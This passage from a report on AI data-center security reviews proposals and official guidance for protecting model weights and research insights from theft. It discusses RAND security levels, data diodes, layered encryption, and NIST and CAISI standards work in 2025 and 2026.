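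Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program that would spread spending across hardware, software, staff and buildings, with further support across all four. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, says that training moves enormous volumes of data between machines inside a cluster, while traditional security concentrates on data that crosses the boundary. The internal traffic does not pass through gateways at the edge of a site.

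Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, concluded that adding controls to ordinary equipment "has limited upside". CSfC is a careful version of that approach. Comer and Young instead treated the data center as a factory, with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few people on site and tight control of everything that comes in.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) applies similar thinking to data centers that only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and joins them with data diodes, devices that physically allow data to pass in only one direction. With a diode, operators don't have to trust a gateway's software to block return traffic, as they would with two firewalls. The design also uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component behaves as specified. According to the report,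 developers can build such a center today with proven technology. But the design would not help a developer that has to keep two training sites in constant contact.

None of these projects protects ideas as well as it protects files. RAND has extended its security levels to algorithmic insights, the discoveries that make training cheaper or models better, and counts 44 ways to steal them. It considers insights harder to protect than weights because they are scattered across an organization. Two tunnels would protect researchers' messages between offices, so they arguably do more for insights than for weights kept in a single building, but they would not stop an employee from remembering an insight and telling an outsider.

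Most developers should first take the weights off laptops, limit how fast the weights can leave their systems, and tighten access to the machines that use them. They should also have one well-maintained layer of encryption on every outside line from the start. The next step is a second layer on the lines that carry weights or research between sites, especially where it needs only a few devices. A second layer is harder to justify on a 100 Tb/s training link, unless the two encryption chips are truly different designs and the developer has already made the computers at each end hard to break into.

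### Official guidance in 2025 and 2026

Governments have so far given developers advice on this subject but few obligations. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued guidance on securing the data that AI systems use. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that it recommends digital signatures on trusted revisions, records of where data came from, and trusted infrastructure. These measures mainly help an organization detect tampering. A digital signature, for example, does not stop anyone from copying a file.

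In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. IAPS had found that no security standard existed specifically for such sites, and recommended building one in phases from current best practice. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* announced a public workshop in July 2026 as part of that work. Several efforts were under way at once. The program that NIST (2026) published included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 (the middle security level), and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with AI developers.

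The same month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for NIST and CAISI. It compares AI data centers with the supercomputers for which NIST already has security guidance, and divides each center into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. The draft leaves the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and the staff to a related project, although several of the thefts described above begin in those areas. Comments closed on 25 September 2026.

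Private organizations may use the NIST guidance voluntarily, but it does not apply to National Security Systems unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. CSfC rules, by contrast, bind agencies and do not apply to a company's own secrets. A developer that handles both classified government work and its own secrets may therefore run two similar links under different rules. The classified link would have an Authorizing Official and yearly renewal, while the company's own link would have only the checks it chooses to pay for.
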